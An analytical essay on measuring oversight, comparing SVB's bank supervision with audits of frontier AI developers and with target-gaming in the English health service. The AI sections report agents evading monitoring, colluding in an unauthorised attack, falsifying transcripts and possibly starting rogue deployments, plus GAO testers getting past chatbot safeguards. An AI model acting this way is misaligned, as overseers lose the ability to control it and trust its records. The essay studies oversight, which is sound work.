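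There were similar cases before SVB. According to the Federal Reserve, the inspector general reviewed 35 banks in 2011 that had failed since 2009 and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time to make the banks' boards deal with them.

Others argue that supervisors missed or underrated the most important problems. A witness for a bank trade association testified to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble management consulting and that examiners should focus on core financial risks. Large banks have an interest in fewer findings, but the list of open findings gives his argument some support. Thirteen were about technology and data, and only one was about interest rates.

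In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk. Until November 2022 they raised these only in conversation or in written advisories, so the weaknesses did not appear in any count of findings. Supervisors also put off a full examination of interest rate risk until late 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company). Earlier, a single examiner had sometimes covered interest rates, investments, liquidity and the bank's risk models within two or three weeks.

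Supervisors also underestimated SVB's liquidity risk. They gave the bank the highest possible liquidity grade until 2021, and still considered its liquidity satisfactory in August 2022. Tarullo reports that about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. Uninsured customers can lose money if a bank fails, so they have good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. SVB's customers were also concentrated in one industry and its investors knew one another, which made the customers more likely to leave together.

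We can compare the two readings by asking what would have happened if SVB had corrected every finding on time. The liquidity findings called for better stress tests (estimates of how much cash the bank would need in a crisis), better plans for raising emergency money and stronger internal checks, but did not require the bank to hold more cash. The interest rate finding called for more reliable forecasts, not fewer long-term bonds. The Federal Reserve's review concludes that better preparation for emergency borrowing would probably not have saved the bank, though it could have made the failure more orderly.

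SVB's stress tests show how a bank can respond to a finding without becoming safer. SVB introduced a new test in 2022, as supervisors had asked. The test showed that by the end of August the bank would have needed about $18 billion more in cash to survive 30 days of stress. Both managers and supervisors treated this as an "operational" shortfall. In October, SVB changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the cash it appeared to need by about $13 billion but left it no better able to repay its customers.

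In early 2023 a team of specialists began checking the new test. Their preliminary view was that it still fell short, mainly because the bank had not justified its assumption that many customers would wait more than 30 days to withdraw their money. Verifying a fix requires this kind of outside check, but the bank failed before the team finished.

The case for the first reading is strongest if we suppose that fixes had come much earlier. A bank with a capable board and risk managers might have noticed the danger in its bonds on its own. In 2022 SVB removed hedges that would have protected it against rising interest rates, and for most of the year it had no chief risk officer. If supervisors had forced it to improve its management in 2019 or 2020, it might not have made these mistakes. But supervisors rated its management satisfactory until 2022, so even this argument depends partly on the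 claim that they underrated a problem.

Underrating therefore explains more of the failure than slow repairs do, although both contributed and each made the other worse. Supervisors saw little reason to hurry a bank whose finances looked strong, and the good grades for liquidity and interest rate risk led them to examine those areas less closely. A high closure rate would not have exposed this, because it would have covered only the problems supervisors had recorded, as they had recorded them.

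The accounts of SVB also have weaknesses as evidence. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered its review only three days after the failure, according to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), and the review came out the following month. The Federal Reserve was judging its own work, though it was unusually critical and released many documents that are normally confidential. Tarullo warns that decisions that seemed reasonable at the time look worse once everyone knows the bank failed, and that reviews of failures leave out the banks that supervisors saved.

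People also disagree about why supervisors acted slowly. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The law firm Davis Polk reads the inspector general's report as attributing the delay to other causes, including a failure to adapt supervision to SVB's main risks. The firm therefore argues that weakening banks' procedural protections would be a mistake. Tarullo reads the same report as a sign that senior officials had made it harder to start enforcement.

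Michael Hsu, who led another federal bank regulator until February 2025, gives a definition that covers both readings in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). He writes that supervision is ineffective when supervisors don't identify or escalate unsafe conditions in time, or wrongly call adequate conditions unsafe. A measure of fixes can help assess escalation, but it can't reveal problems that nobody identified. Supervisors can even score well on it by raising false alarms, since a company can usually close a finding quickly if little was wrong.

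### Whether findings make banks safer

Research on bank supervision is more encouraging than the case of one failed bank. Tarullo concludes that the published studies, taken together, suggest supervision has made banks safer, though their results are inconsistent. The studies address different questions, and most of the researchers work for banking agencies because outsiders can't see the confidential data.

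This evidence supports counting fixes only indirectly. Many of the studies, like the thrift study, compare banks that received more supervision with banks that received less. They can show that supervision reduced risk, but not how. A bank might become safer because it corrected a particular finding, because it expected another examination, or because its managers grew more cautious after talking to supervisors. To test the closure rate as a measure, researchers would need to compare similar banks that did and did not correct similar findings, and see which had more trouble later. Even that comparison could mislead, because well-run banks probably correct their findings faster and would have had less trouble anyway.

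Supervisors' standards also change over time. Tarullo cites a recent study, based on confidential data, which found that examiners become stricter after periods of financial stress and more permissive when the economy is growing. If examiners also become more willing to accept a bank's corrections in good times, closure rates will rise even if the banks have not improved. Closure rates from different years are therefore hard to compare unless someone has rechecked a sample of closed findings by the same standard each time.

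### The Federal Reserve's focus on material financial risk

After SVB failed, the Federal Reserve at first responded by issuing more findings, an increase Barr described in February 2024, as reported in Independent Banker's *Barr* (2024). Since 2025 the Fed has moved in the other direction. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, describes a shift towards "identifying and remediating material financial risk" in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), and says that supervisors now prioritise matters that lead to a bank's failure.

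Several other changes followed the same approach. In October 2025 the two other main federal bank regulators proposed generally limiting "unsafe or unsound" practices, the legal basis for many enforcement actions, to those likely to cause material financial harm. In November the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large bank with deficient governance can count as well managed if its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. It also planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%, according to a press report that Tarullo cites.

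The case for the new focus is that supervisors have limited time and long lists of findings use it up. At SVB, supervisors pursued 13 findings about technology and data while putting off a full examination of interest rate risk. Tarullo, who opposes the new policy, concedes part of this argument. He says senior officials keep adding to the list of subjects examiners must cover. Examiners then have a reason to issue MRAs for fairly small problems, to show they have covered everything, and have less time to investigate a danger that isn't on the list.

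Recording fewer minor findings would also make the closure rate more informative. In the example with 90 minor findings and ten severe ones, a supervisor who recorded only the severe ones would report a closure rate of 0% instead of 90%.

The main objection is that weak procedures often cause financial losses later, and supervisors may not know which ones will. Tarullo calls the focus on material financial risk "badly misguided". He points out that the procedures supervisors now treat as less important could include checks on the models a bank uses to estimate its losses. Outsiders may not learn that supervisors neglected something important until a market shock exposes it.

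SVB is a good test of this objection because its finances looked healthy by the usual measures. Accounting rules let it leave most of the fall in its bonds' value out of its official capital. At the end of 2022 it reported about $15 billion of equity, but with all its bonds valued at market prices, the figure would have been about minus $3 billion. In August 2022 supervisors rated its capital and liquidity satisfactory and its governance deficient. Under the new system, SVB could have counted as well managed with those ratings, seven months before it collapsed.

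Supervisors were right to worry about SVB's management but spent too little time on its bonds and deposits. A better rule would give priority to any weakness that could hide or increase a company's largest risks, whether it appears in the accounts or in a procedure. Under that rule, SVB's unreliable interest rate forecasts would have taken priority over many smaller faults in its paperwork.

Supervisors must also decide who confirms that a bank has fixed a problem. They can test the fix themselves or rely on the bank's internal auditors, who know its systems well and can check the work sooner. Supervisors with fewer staff have more reason to rely on the bank. This would have been risky at SVB, where internal auditors had reported errors in the bank's interest rate models as early as December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them corrected. In May 2022 supervisors issued an MRIA about the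 internal auditors. A sensible compromise would be to let internal auditors confirm fixes for minor problems, while supervisors test the fix for every severe problem and recheck a random sample of the rest.

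## What the record at AI developers shows so far

The closest thing to a closure rate for frontier AI developers comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler used public documents to check whether companies and governments act on the problems that outside evaluators find. For most of the serious problems, they could find no adequate public response from the company.

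Their figures cover many reports but little of what happens inside a company after it receives one. A few assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI show more of this. In one of them, a single evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses in three weeks.

### How the researchers counted responses

Casper and his co-authors collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, about 2.5 each. Most evaluations are narrower than a full audit, since they often test one model for one kind of risk.

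Many findings of this kind need no response, such as an evaluator's report that a new model is no better than the last one at a dangerous task. The researchers therefore kept only adverse findings that rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. This left 211 findings, 19% of the total.

Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a "specific and proportionate" response. The company had to publicly describe a particular measure, not just make a general promise to improve safety, and explicitly link it to the outside finding. Such measures could include a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

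They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%). The other 25 each had one, or about one documented response for every 18 reports.

The researchers also found signs that policymakers had used 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. The 19% isn't directly comparable with the 14% for companies, because it also covers the 32 findings that did not meet the criteria for significant risk.

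Setting the criteria in advance makes the study more convincing because it left the researchers less room to pick findings that would embarrass the companies. Using developers' own frameworks also helps, because it makes it harder for a company to claim that the researchers invented the hazards, though it could still dispute how they applied the frameworks.

### What a missing response can mean

The 86% is the share of significant findings with no adequate response on the public record. The share that developers left unfixed could be much lower. A company may have good reason to fix a security weakness quietly, since a detailed announcement could help attackers. It might also release a new model with better safeguards without saying which criticisms prompted them, or its own staff might have found the problem first.

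Federal agencies carry out about three quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years. To match that rate, developers would need to have fixed 134 of the 179 problems. Only 25 have a documented response, so another 109 fixes would have to be private or uncredited, which is 71% of the 154 findings without one. That is possible, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

Developers may also think that some findings were not serious enough to need a response. Suppose they could show this for 90 of the 179 findings, all of them among the 154 without a documented response. The 25 documented responses would still cover only 28% of the remaining 89 findings.

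No developer appears to have replied to the study in public. Judging by OpenAI's earlier statements, one likely objection is that outside tests can be wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) discusses what makes an evaluation of a frontier model valid, and a company could fairly argue that a finding from a badly designed test doesn't call for a fix. Some evaluators share this worry. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

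The study's definition of a response is weak against this objection because it counts only specific measures. A developer that published a convincing rebuttal would get the same score as one that ignored the report. A separate category for findings that a company publicly disputed with reasons would be fairer.

Timing also affects the rate. A finding from August 2026 had less than four months to draw a response before the study came out, while one from March 2023 had more than three years. But many of the older findings probably concern models that developers have since replaced. A separate rate for each year's findings, with a fixed time allowed for a response, would make the figures easier to interpret.

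These points suggest that developers may have done more than the study recorded. But the definition of a documented response doesn't require anyone to test whether the measure worked, so some of the 25 may have failed. If a fifth had failed, only 20 of the 179 findings, or 11%, would have a documented response that worked.

The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify. The study supports this conclusion. The lack of evidence is a problem even if the companies have fixed nearly everything without publicizing it, because regulators and the public can't give them credit for work they can't see.

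### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 METR carried out what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the internal monitoring and security systems that watch the AI agents working inside Anthropic, to find their weaknesses. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and that Anthropic staff answered his questions throughout.

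Rein found several new vulnerabilities, including a fault that left some agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that fault within 24 hours and had patched some of the others by the time METR announced the exercise on 25 March. METR doesn't say how many vulnerabilities there were, how many are still unpatched or who tested the patches. The public record therefore doesn't show that any of the fixes were verified.

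The fault that Anthropic fixed in a day also shows how strict the Belfer Center's definition is. METR gave the public account of the repair. Unless Anthropic also described the repair and linked it to Rein's work, the finding would count as having no documented response, despite the quick repair.

The severity of the vulnerabilities is harder to judge. METR says that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, but Rein called one "pretty severe". Both judgements can be right, because the agents of the time seemed to know too little about the monitoring to exploit its weaknesses. Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the system depended on this ignorance.

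A vulnerability could therefore become more dangerous even if the vulnerability itself stayed the same. If Anthropic gave its agents a more capable model, or trained a model on the code for the monitoring system, an open finding from March might need a higher grade. To keep the list of open findings current, someone would need to review the grades whenever the company adopted a stronger model.

Rein also guessed at what remained, suspecting that the system contained at least five to 20 basic vulnerabilities that agents could exploit. If he had found five others, his detection rate would have been between 20% and 50%. This calculation is only illustrative, because METR doesn't say how many he found and his estimate might include some of those. The estimate is also one person's impression, and nobody tested it by planting problems or sending in a second team. Still, few auditors publish any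 estimate of what they missed, and it would be useful if more did.

Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some of METR's staff saw a redacted version. The public had only a short summary until May, when METR included more detail in its first Frontier Risk Report. For that report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

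METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This conclusion may be more important than any single fault in Anthropic's monitoring, but a count of fixes would not capture it well. Unlike a fault that a company can patch in a day, the risk of a rogue deployment has no single correction. Someone would have to reassess the models and the monitoring and decide whether the risk had become acceptable. A programme that counted only closed findings would give its auditors a reason to report more small faults and fewer conclusions like METR's.

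### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for six days in total. They explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together its data, so the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set on 15 and 16 August.

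If the investigators had stopped after the first visit, the number of completed audits would have been the same, but their conclusions would have rested on much weaker evidence. They say the broader data greatly strengthened the report.

By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They could not read it all themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also had no direct access to relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure and could not query the model involved, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

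OpenAI already knew about the attack, so the investigators' contribution was to explain it. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the falsifications the investigators saw were all easy to notice. Even so, auditors rely on such records to learn what agents did and can no longer assume they are accurate.

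The investigation's scope left out most of what an overseer would need to judge the response. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July. According to Greenblatt, the company has said elsewhere that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators did not examine either of these, or assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned corrections would prevent another attack.

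OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on the investigation, without first showing it to the outside team or asking the team to confirm it. In a statement quoted by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed model development" in response to the attack, but the investigation could not show whether the company's repairs worked.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the report.

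The evaluators also admit they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this influenced some of what they wrote and redacted. They stand by their main conclusions, and there's no sign that they hid a major problem. But an evaluator that needs an invitation has a reason to be gentle, even if the company isn't paying it. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided. Findings from invited assessors may therefore understate the problems, though nobody knows by how much.

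### Tests by government bodies

Government testers depend less on staying on good terms with developers, although institutes that need access to unreleased models still rely on cooperation. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British institute's main task as measuring capabilities that may pose risks. The results are hard to trace from finding to fix because a dangerous capability is not a fault in the usual sense. If a model can help with a serious cyberattack, its developer may leave the capability in place and add a safeguard that blocks such requests. Repeating the capability test would not show whether the safeguard works, so someone must test it separately.

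The Belfer Center study's headline figures combine reports from government institutes with those from academics and private evaluators, so they don't show whether developers respond more readily to a government. Separate rates for each group would be especially useful to legislators deciding whether to leave audits to private organisations.

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested safeguards directly by covertly using four popular AI platforms, Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, to see whether the platforms would help plan an attack. All four refused some requests or took other protective steps. The investigators still got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO finished its report in October and made it public on 18 November, the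 same day as the Belfer Center study.

All four companies replied in writing and described their work to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic objected that the tests captured one point in time and included too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare platforms, and GAO agreed. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer answers, and it asked where some details in the plans had come from. GAO answered that the platform had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

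Anthropic's objection is a good reason not to rank the four platforms, but it does little to weaken the main finding, because one success is enough to show that a person can get past a safeguard. The small number of trials matters more for measuring improvement. If GAO tried again next year and failed, it would need many more attempts to show that the safeguards had become stronger and that its investigators had not just been unlucky.

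The public can't tell whether any particular weakness GAO found has been fixed, because the detailed findings don't name the platforms and GAO withheld the methods that got past the safeguards. Withholding the methods is sensible, since publishing them would help attackers. GAO could give each company the details in private, repeat the tests after an agreed period and publish only whether the methods still worked. MeriTalk mentions no such retest.

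### The cases under both measures

The table counts each report or assessment as one audit, although they differ greatly in depth.

| Case | Audits completed | Problems found | Corrections | Fixes confirmed by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 1 | Several new vulnerabilities | Some patched, one within 24 hours | None reported |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 1 | Detailed explanation of a known failure | Outside the scope | None |
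| GAO's covert tests | 1, covering four platforms | Safeguards bypassed on all four | Companies described their work in general terms | None reported |
| Reports in the Belfer Center study | 449 | 179 significant findings | 25 documented responses | Not part of the definition |

Counting audits reveals almost nothing about these cases, because the two embedded assessments count the same as any two of the 449 reports. Counting the time spent would be only a little better. Rein worked for about 15 days, if he kept to a five-day week, and the three investigators at OpenAI spent at most 18 person-days on site. The totals are close, but Rein was looking for unknown weaknesses in a working system, while the investigators were reconstructing an attack that had already happened.

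Counting the problems found and fixed distinguishes the cases better, and the assessment at Anthropic scores highest. It mostly deserves this, because it led to corrections before anyone reported harm from those faults. The measure is less fair to the investigation at OpenAI, which scores nothing for fixes because the company excluded them from the investigation's scope. A good explanation of an attack can help many developers avoid a similar one, and a count of one company's fixes would not include that benefit.

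Rein found several vulnerabilities on his own, while the 449 reports produced 211 adverse findings, fewer than one for every two reports. Embedded assessments may therefore find far more than ordinary evaluations do, but the comparison is rough. Many of the reports measured capabilities rather than faults, and Rein may have counted smaller problems than the Belfer Center researchers would have. He was also the first outsider to examine these systems in this way, so a second visit to Anthropic would give a better idea of what embedded assessments usually find.

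The Anthropic case shows that access can matter more than the number of reports. Testing a finished model from outside the company would probably not have revealed that some of the company's internal agents were unmonitored. Another hundred reports based on such testing would have raised the audit count and might still have missed the fault.

More evidence should come from the four organisations that OpenAI engaged in November. They have had only a few weeks, and none appears to have published results from the new assessments yet. When they finish, the number of completed audits will rise by at least four, but outsiders will learn how many problems were fixed only if OpenAI or the assessors say what changed.

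Charnock and colleagues propose a way to make this routine. Evaluators would work inside a developer continuously and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, including any recommendations that the company had not yet addressed. The developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report its progress. Evaluators would also test whether corrections remained effective. Casper co-authored both this paper and the Belfer Center study, so the two are not independent arguments for the same reforms. But the proposal would supply most of the information that he and his colleagues could not find for that study.

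METR could confirm some of the fixes at Anthropic before a permanent arrangement is in place. Rein's exercise produced records of covert attacks, which METR expects to be useful for improving the monitoring. With Anthropic's agreement, someone outside the company could repeat those attacks on the current system and publish how many still succeed. They would need to add some new attacks, because a system that stops every attack from March may still miss others.

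## How each measure changes behaviour once it becomes a target

An overseer's count of audits, findings or fixes gives people a reason to change how they work only if something depends on it. Auditors whose pay depends on the count, or developers whose reputation does, have an incentive to raise it, and the easiest way to do so may have nothing to do with safety.

Goodhart's law, from the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people's behaviour. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and distort the work it measures. Neither law predicts how large the distortion will be or explains when a target is worth having despite it.

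### Dividing an auditor's hours

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models workers who have several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. An auditor faces a similar choice when dividing 100 hours between short audits, which the programme counts, and deep investigation, which it doesn't.

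Suppose each short audit takes ten hours. Short audits show which systems look suspicious and investigation shows what is wrong with them, so the programme needs both. A simple formula with this property is:

**value = √(hours on short audits × hours on investigation)**

Suppose also that an auditor paid a flat fee prefers difficult problems and spends only 20 hours on short audits. For each $100 of bonus offered per short audit, the auditor moves another ten hours to short audits.

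| Bonus per short audit | Hours on short audits | Short audits completed | Hours on investigation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 | 80 | 40 |
| $300 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| $600 | 80 | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| $800 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus is best here because the auditor would otherwise neglect the short audits. With a $600 bonus, the auditor completes four times as many audits as with no bonus, but the work is worth no more. With an $800 bonus, the auditor completes the most audits, but the work is worthless. If the auditor had divided the time equally on a flat fee, any bonus would have made the work less valuable.

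Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a more general rule. If the employer can measure the counted work exactly and can't measure the other work at all, then:

**best reward for an hour of counted work = value of that hour − (value of an hour of uncounted work × uncounted hours lost)**

Suppose an extra hour of short audits prevents $300 of harm, and an extra hour of investigation prevents $500. If each extra hour of short audits takes a full hour from investigation, the formula gives $300 − $500 = −$200, so the programme should pay no bonus. If the auditor works longer and investigation loses only 12 minutes, which would have prevented $100 of harm, the best reward is $300 − $100 = $200. The reward should be smaller than that if the count is unreliable and the auditor dislikes risk, because luck would then decide part of the auditor's pay.

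In one of their cases, it is best to pay no bonus for the task that can be measured. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't easily measure attention to detail. If that attention is essential and the builder can freely shift effort between speed and care, any bonus for speed would lead the builder to stop taking care. A flat fee works better in the model, which assumes that people willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as their employer asks. Whether flat fees would suit auditors depends on that assumption, because an auditor who wants to do as little as possible would do poor work under one.

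Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the other tasks to someone else, with weaker ones. An audit programme could pay one team for each short audit and another a fixed salary for investigations. Rules about how people use their time can also replace rewards. In the example above, a rule that reserved 50 hours for investigation would keep the value at 50 even with an $800 bonus, if someone checked how the auditor spent those hours.

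### Health targets in England

From 2001 the English health service tried strong targets on a large scale, giving hospitals, and later ambulance services, a yearly rating of zero to three stars based on a few key targets and many lesser ones. In the first year 12 hospitals received no stars and six of their chief executives lost their jobs, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009).

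English ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Three of 32 services did so in 2000–01, before star ratings covered them, and 26 of 31 did by 2004–05. Wales had the same target but no star ratings, and its service missed by so much that the target was eventually cut to 60%. English services had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and only one reached 75% of those calls within eight minutes in any of the five years.

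Some of the improvement was false. Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that inspectors found evidence of "corrected" response times at a third of ambulance services. In accurate records, the number of responses falls fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had changed slightly longer times to meet the target. Services also disagreed about which calls were most urgent, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

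Hospital emergency departments had a target of four hours or less for each patient's stay. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients within the limit, but only 77% of patients in a survey said their visit had been that short. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waits probably did get shorter, but by less than the hospitals reported.

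Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waits. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

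Gwyn Bevan co-wrote both of these papers, yet in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) he argues that targets did not do more harm than good and that they brought real improvements in care. Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* examined the four-hour target at all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. It found dramatically shorter waits and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted.

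The four-hour target seems to have saved lives, which is the best evidence in its favour. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimates that it shortened visits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced deaths by 14%. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. An earlier version of the paper (2018) concludes that the shorter waits probably saved the lives, not the extra admissions. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that the target prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13 alone, at a cost similar to that of other treatments the health service pays for.

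The fall in deaths is convincing because the four-hour target did not reward it. Hospitals could meet the target by falsifying waiting times, but doing so wouldn't keep patients alive. The cases of gaming could also be real, since an average over 155 trusts could hide serious abuse at a few of them.

The four-hour target may have worked because a shorter wait directly benefits the patient. Completing an AI audit doesn't directly benefit anyone, so the same argument gives weaker support to a target for completed audits. It gives more support to a target for repairing dangerous faults, but only if developers actually fix them.

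### When completed audits are the target

A target for the number of completed audits encourages supervisors to choose short, easy audits. OSHA had this problem when it counted all inspections equally, and later reduced it by giving complex inspections more weight. AI developers may also prefer short audits because they take up less of their engineers' time, so neither side has much reason to ask for a longer one.

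Other regulators are adopting similar targets for their own work. Australia's competition regulator aims to decide about 80% of company mergers within 20 working days, and reported 91% for the first quarter of 2026, according to Starling Insights' *How Regulators Are Measuring Their Own Performance* (2026). That figure measures the regulator's speed, but not whether it approved a merger it should have blocked. Canada's financial regulator publishes the progress of firms that have applied for its approval, but firms that withdraw may disappear from the list. A count of completed AI audits would likewise omit any that the auditor abandoned because the developer refused access. Also publishing the number of audits started would reveal those cases.

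An audit can also be complete and badly wrong. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids. No evidence links this failure to a target, but the audit would have counted as a success under a target for completed audits.

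Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports disagreement about whether compulsory AI audits will be better or worse than voluntary ones. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, is more worried about companies testing their models for show, and says strong legal requirements can prevent this.

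O'Shaughnessy is right about laws that require little, and Bauer-Kahan's claim depends on how much a law requires. The Illinois Act specifies what an audit report must contain but sets no minimum for hours or testing. A developer that wants only to comply could therefore hire an auditor who mostly reads documents.

### When findings are the target

Minor problems are usually quicker to find than severe ones. Suppose an auditor can find a minor problem every five hours or a severe one every 50. In 100 hours, the auditor could find 20 minor problems or two severe ones. If the auditor's bonus is proportional to the number of findings, looking for severe problems instead of minor ones reduces the bonus by 90%.

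A severe finding would have to count as much as ten minor ones to remove the temptation to look for minor problems instead. If each 50-hour search for a severe problem has only a 50% chance of finding one, a severe finding would have to count as much as 20 minor ones. But a weight that high gives auditors a reason to label minor problems as severe, so someone else should grade the findings.

Quotas for findings can also harm the people being examined. Witnesses at US Senate hearings in 1997 accused the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, of pressing its staff for enforcement results in ways that harmed taxpayers. The next year Congress passed a law that bars the agency from using records of enforcement results, such as property seized or extra tax charged, to evaluate employees or set quotas for them. The law also requires managers to judge employees partly on whether they treat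 taxpayers fairly.

The law still lets the agency collect these figures and use them to understand its work as a whole. AI audit programmes could adopt the same rule by publishing the number of findings each year but forbidding audit firms to base anyone's pay on it. Under this rule, managers lose one way of spotting an examiner who barely looks. Seizures of property fell steeply after 1998, although the same law also created new grounds for firing employees, which may have made them more cautious. Managers could better judge AI auditors by testing them with planted problems.

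Another option is to count decisions that changed because someone objected. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want AI developers to publish how many decisions were challenged, how many were changed and how many were stopped. They warn that "a count of stops is not a score" and consider the number of changed decisions more informative. This number would credit an auditor who persuaded a developer to delay a risky release, which a list of faults might leave out. But a developer could easily raise it by proposing reckless plans that it never meant to carry out.

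### When fixes are the target

An auditor can raise a developer's closure rate by leaving hard problems out of the report. Suppose an audit uncovers five easy problems and five hard ones, and the developer fixes only the easy ones. The closure rate is 50% if the auditor reports all ten problems, but 100% if the auditor reports only the easy ones. Leaving out the hard ones makes both the auditor and the developer look better, although the developer has done the same work.

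Mild wording has a similar effect. A developer could close a finding worded as "strengthen monitoring" by adding one alarm, but would have to do much more if the wording were "detect 48 of 50 specified attacks".

An auditor may also close a finding because the developer has promised to fix it. For example, the developer says that a new monitoring system will be ready in June, the auditor marks the problem as resolved, and nobody notices if the system isn't ready by then. Findings with an agreed plan should therefore have their own category and stay open until someone tests the result.

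Hospital waiting lists, which are much like lists of open findings, show how this kind of target can go wrong. Bevan and Hood cite a government audit which found that nine English hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three of the trusts had done this for about three years or more. Some of the adjustments were made by junior staff following a mistaken procedure, while others looked deliberate. Five of the nine cases came to light only after outside pressure.

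Hospitals also had to find a bed for each emergency patient within 12 hours of the decision to admit them. Some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Silicon Valley Bank similarly changed the assumptions in its stress test, which reduced the cash it needed on paper. An AI developer could do the same by reclassifying a fault as a "known limitation".

The best protection is to write the test for closing a finding when the auditor first records that finding. At that point neither side knows how hard the repair will be, so they have less reason to choose an easy test. The developer should be able to ask for a change later if the test is faulty, but the original test should stay on the record.

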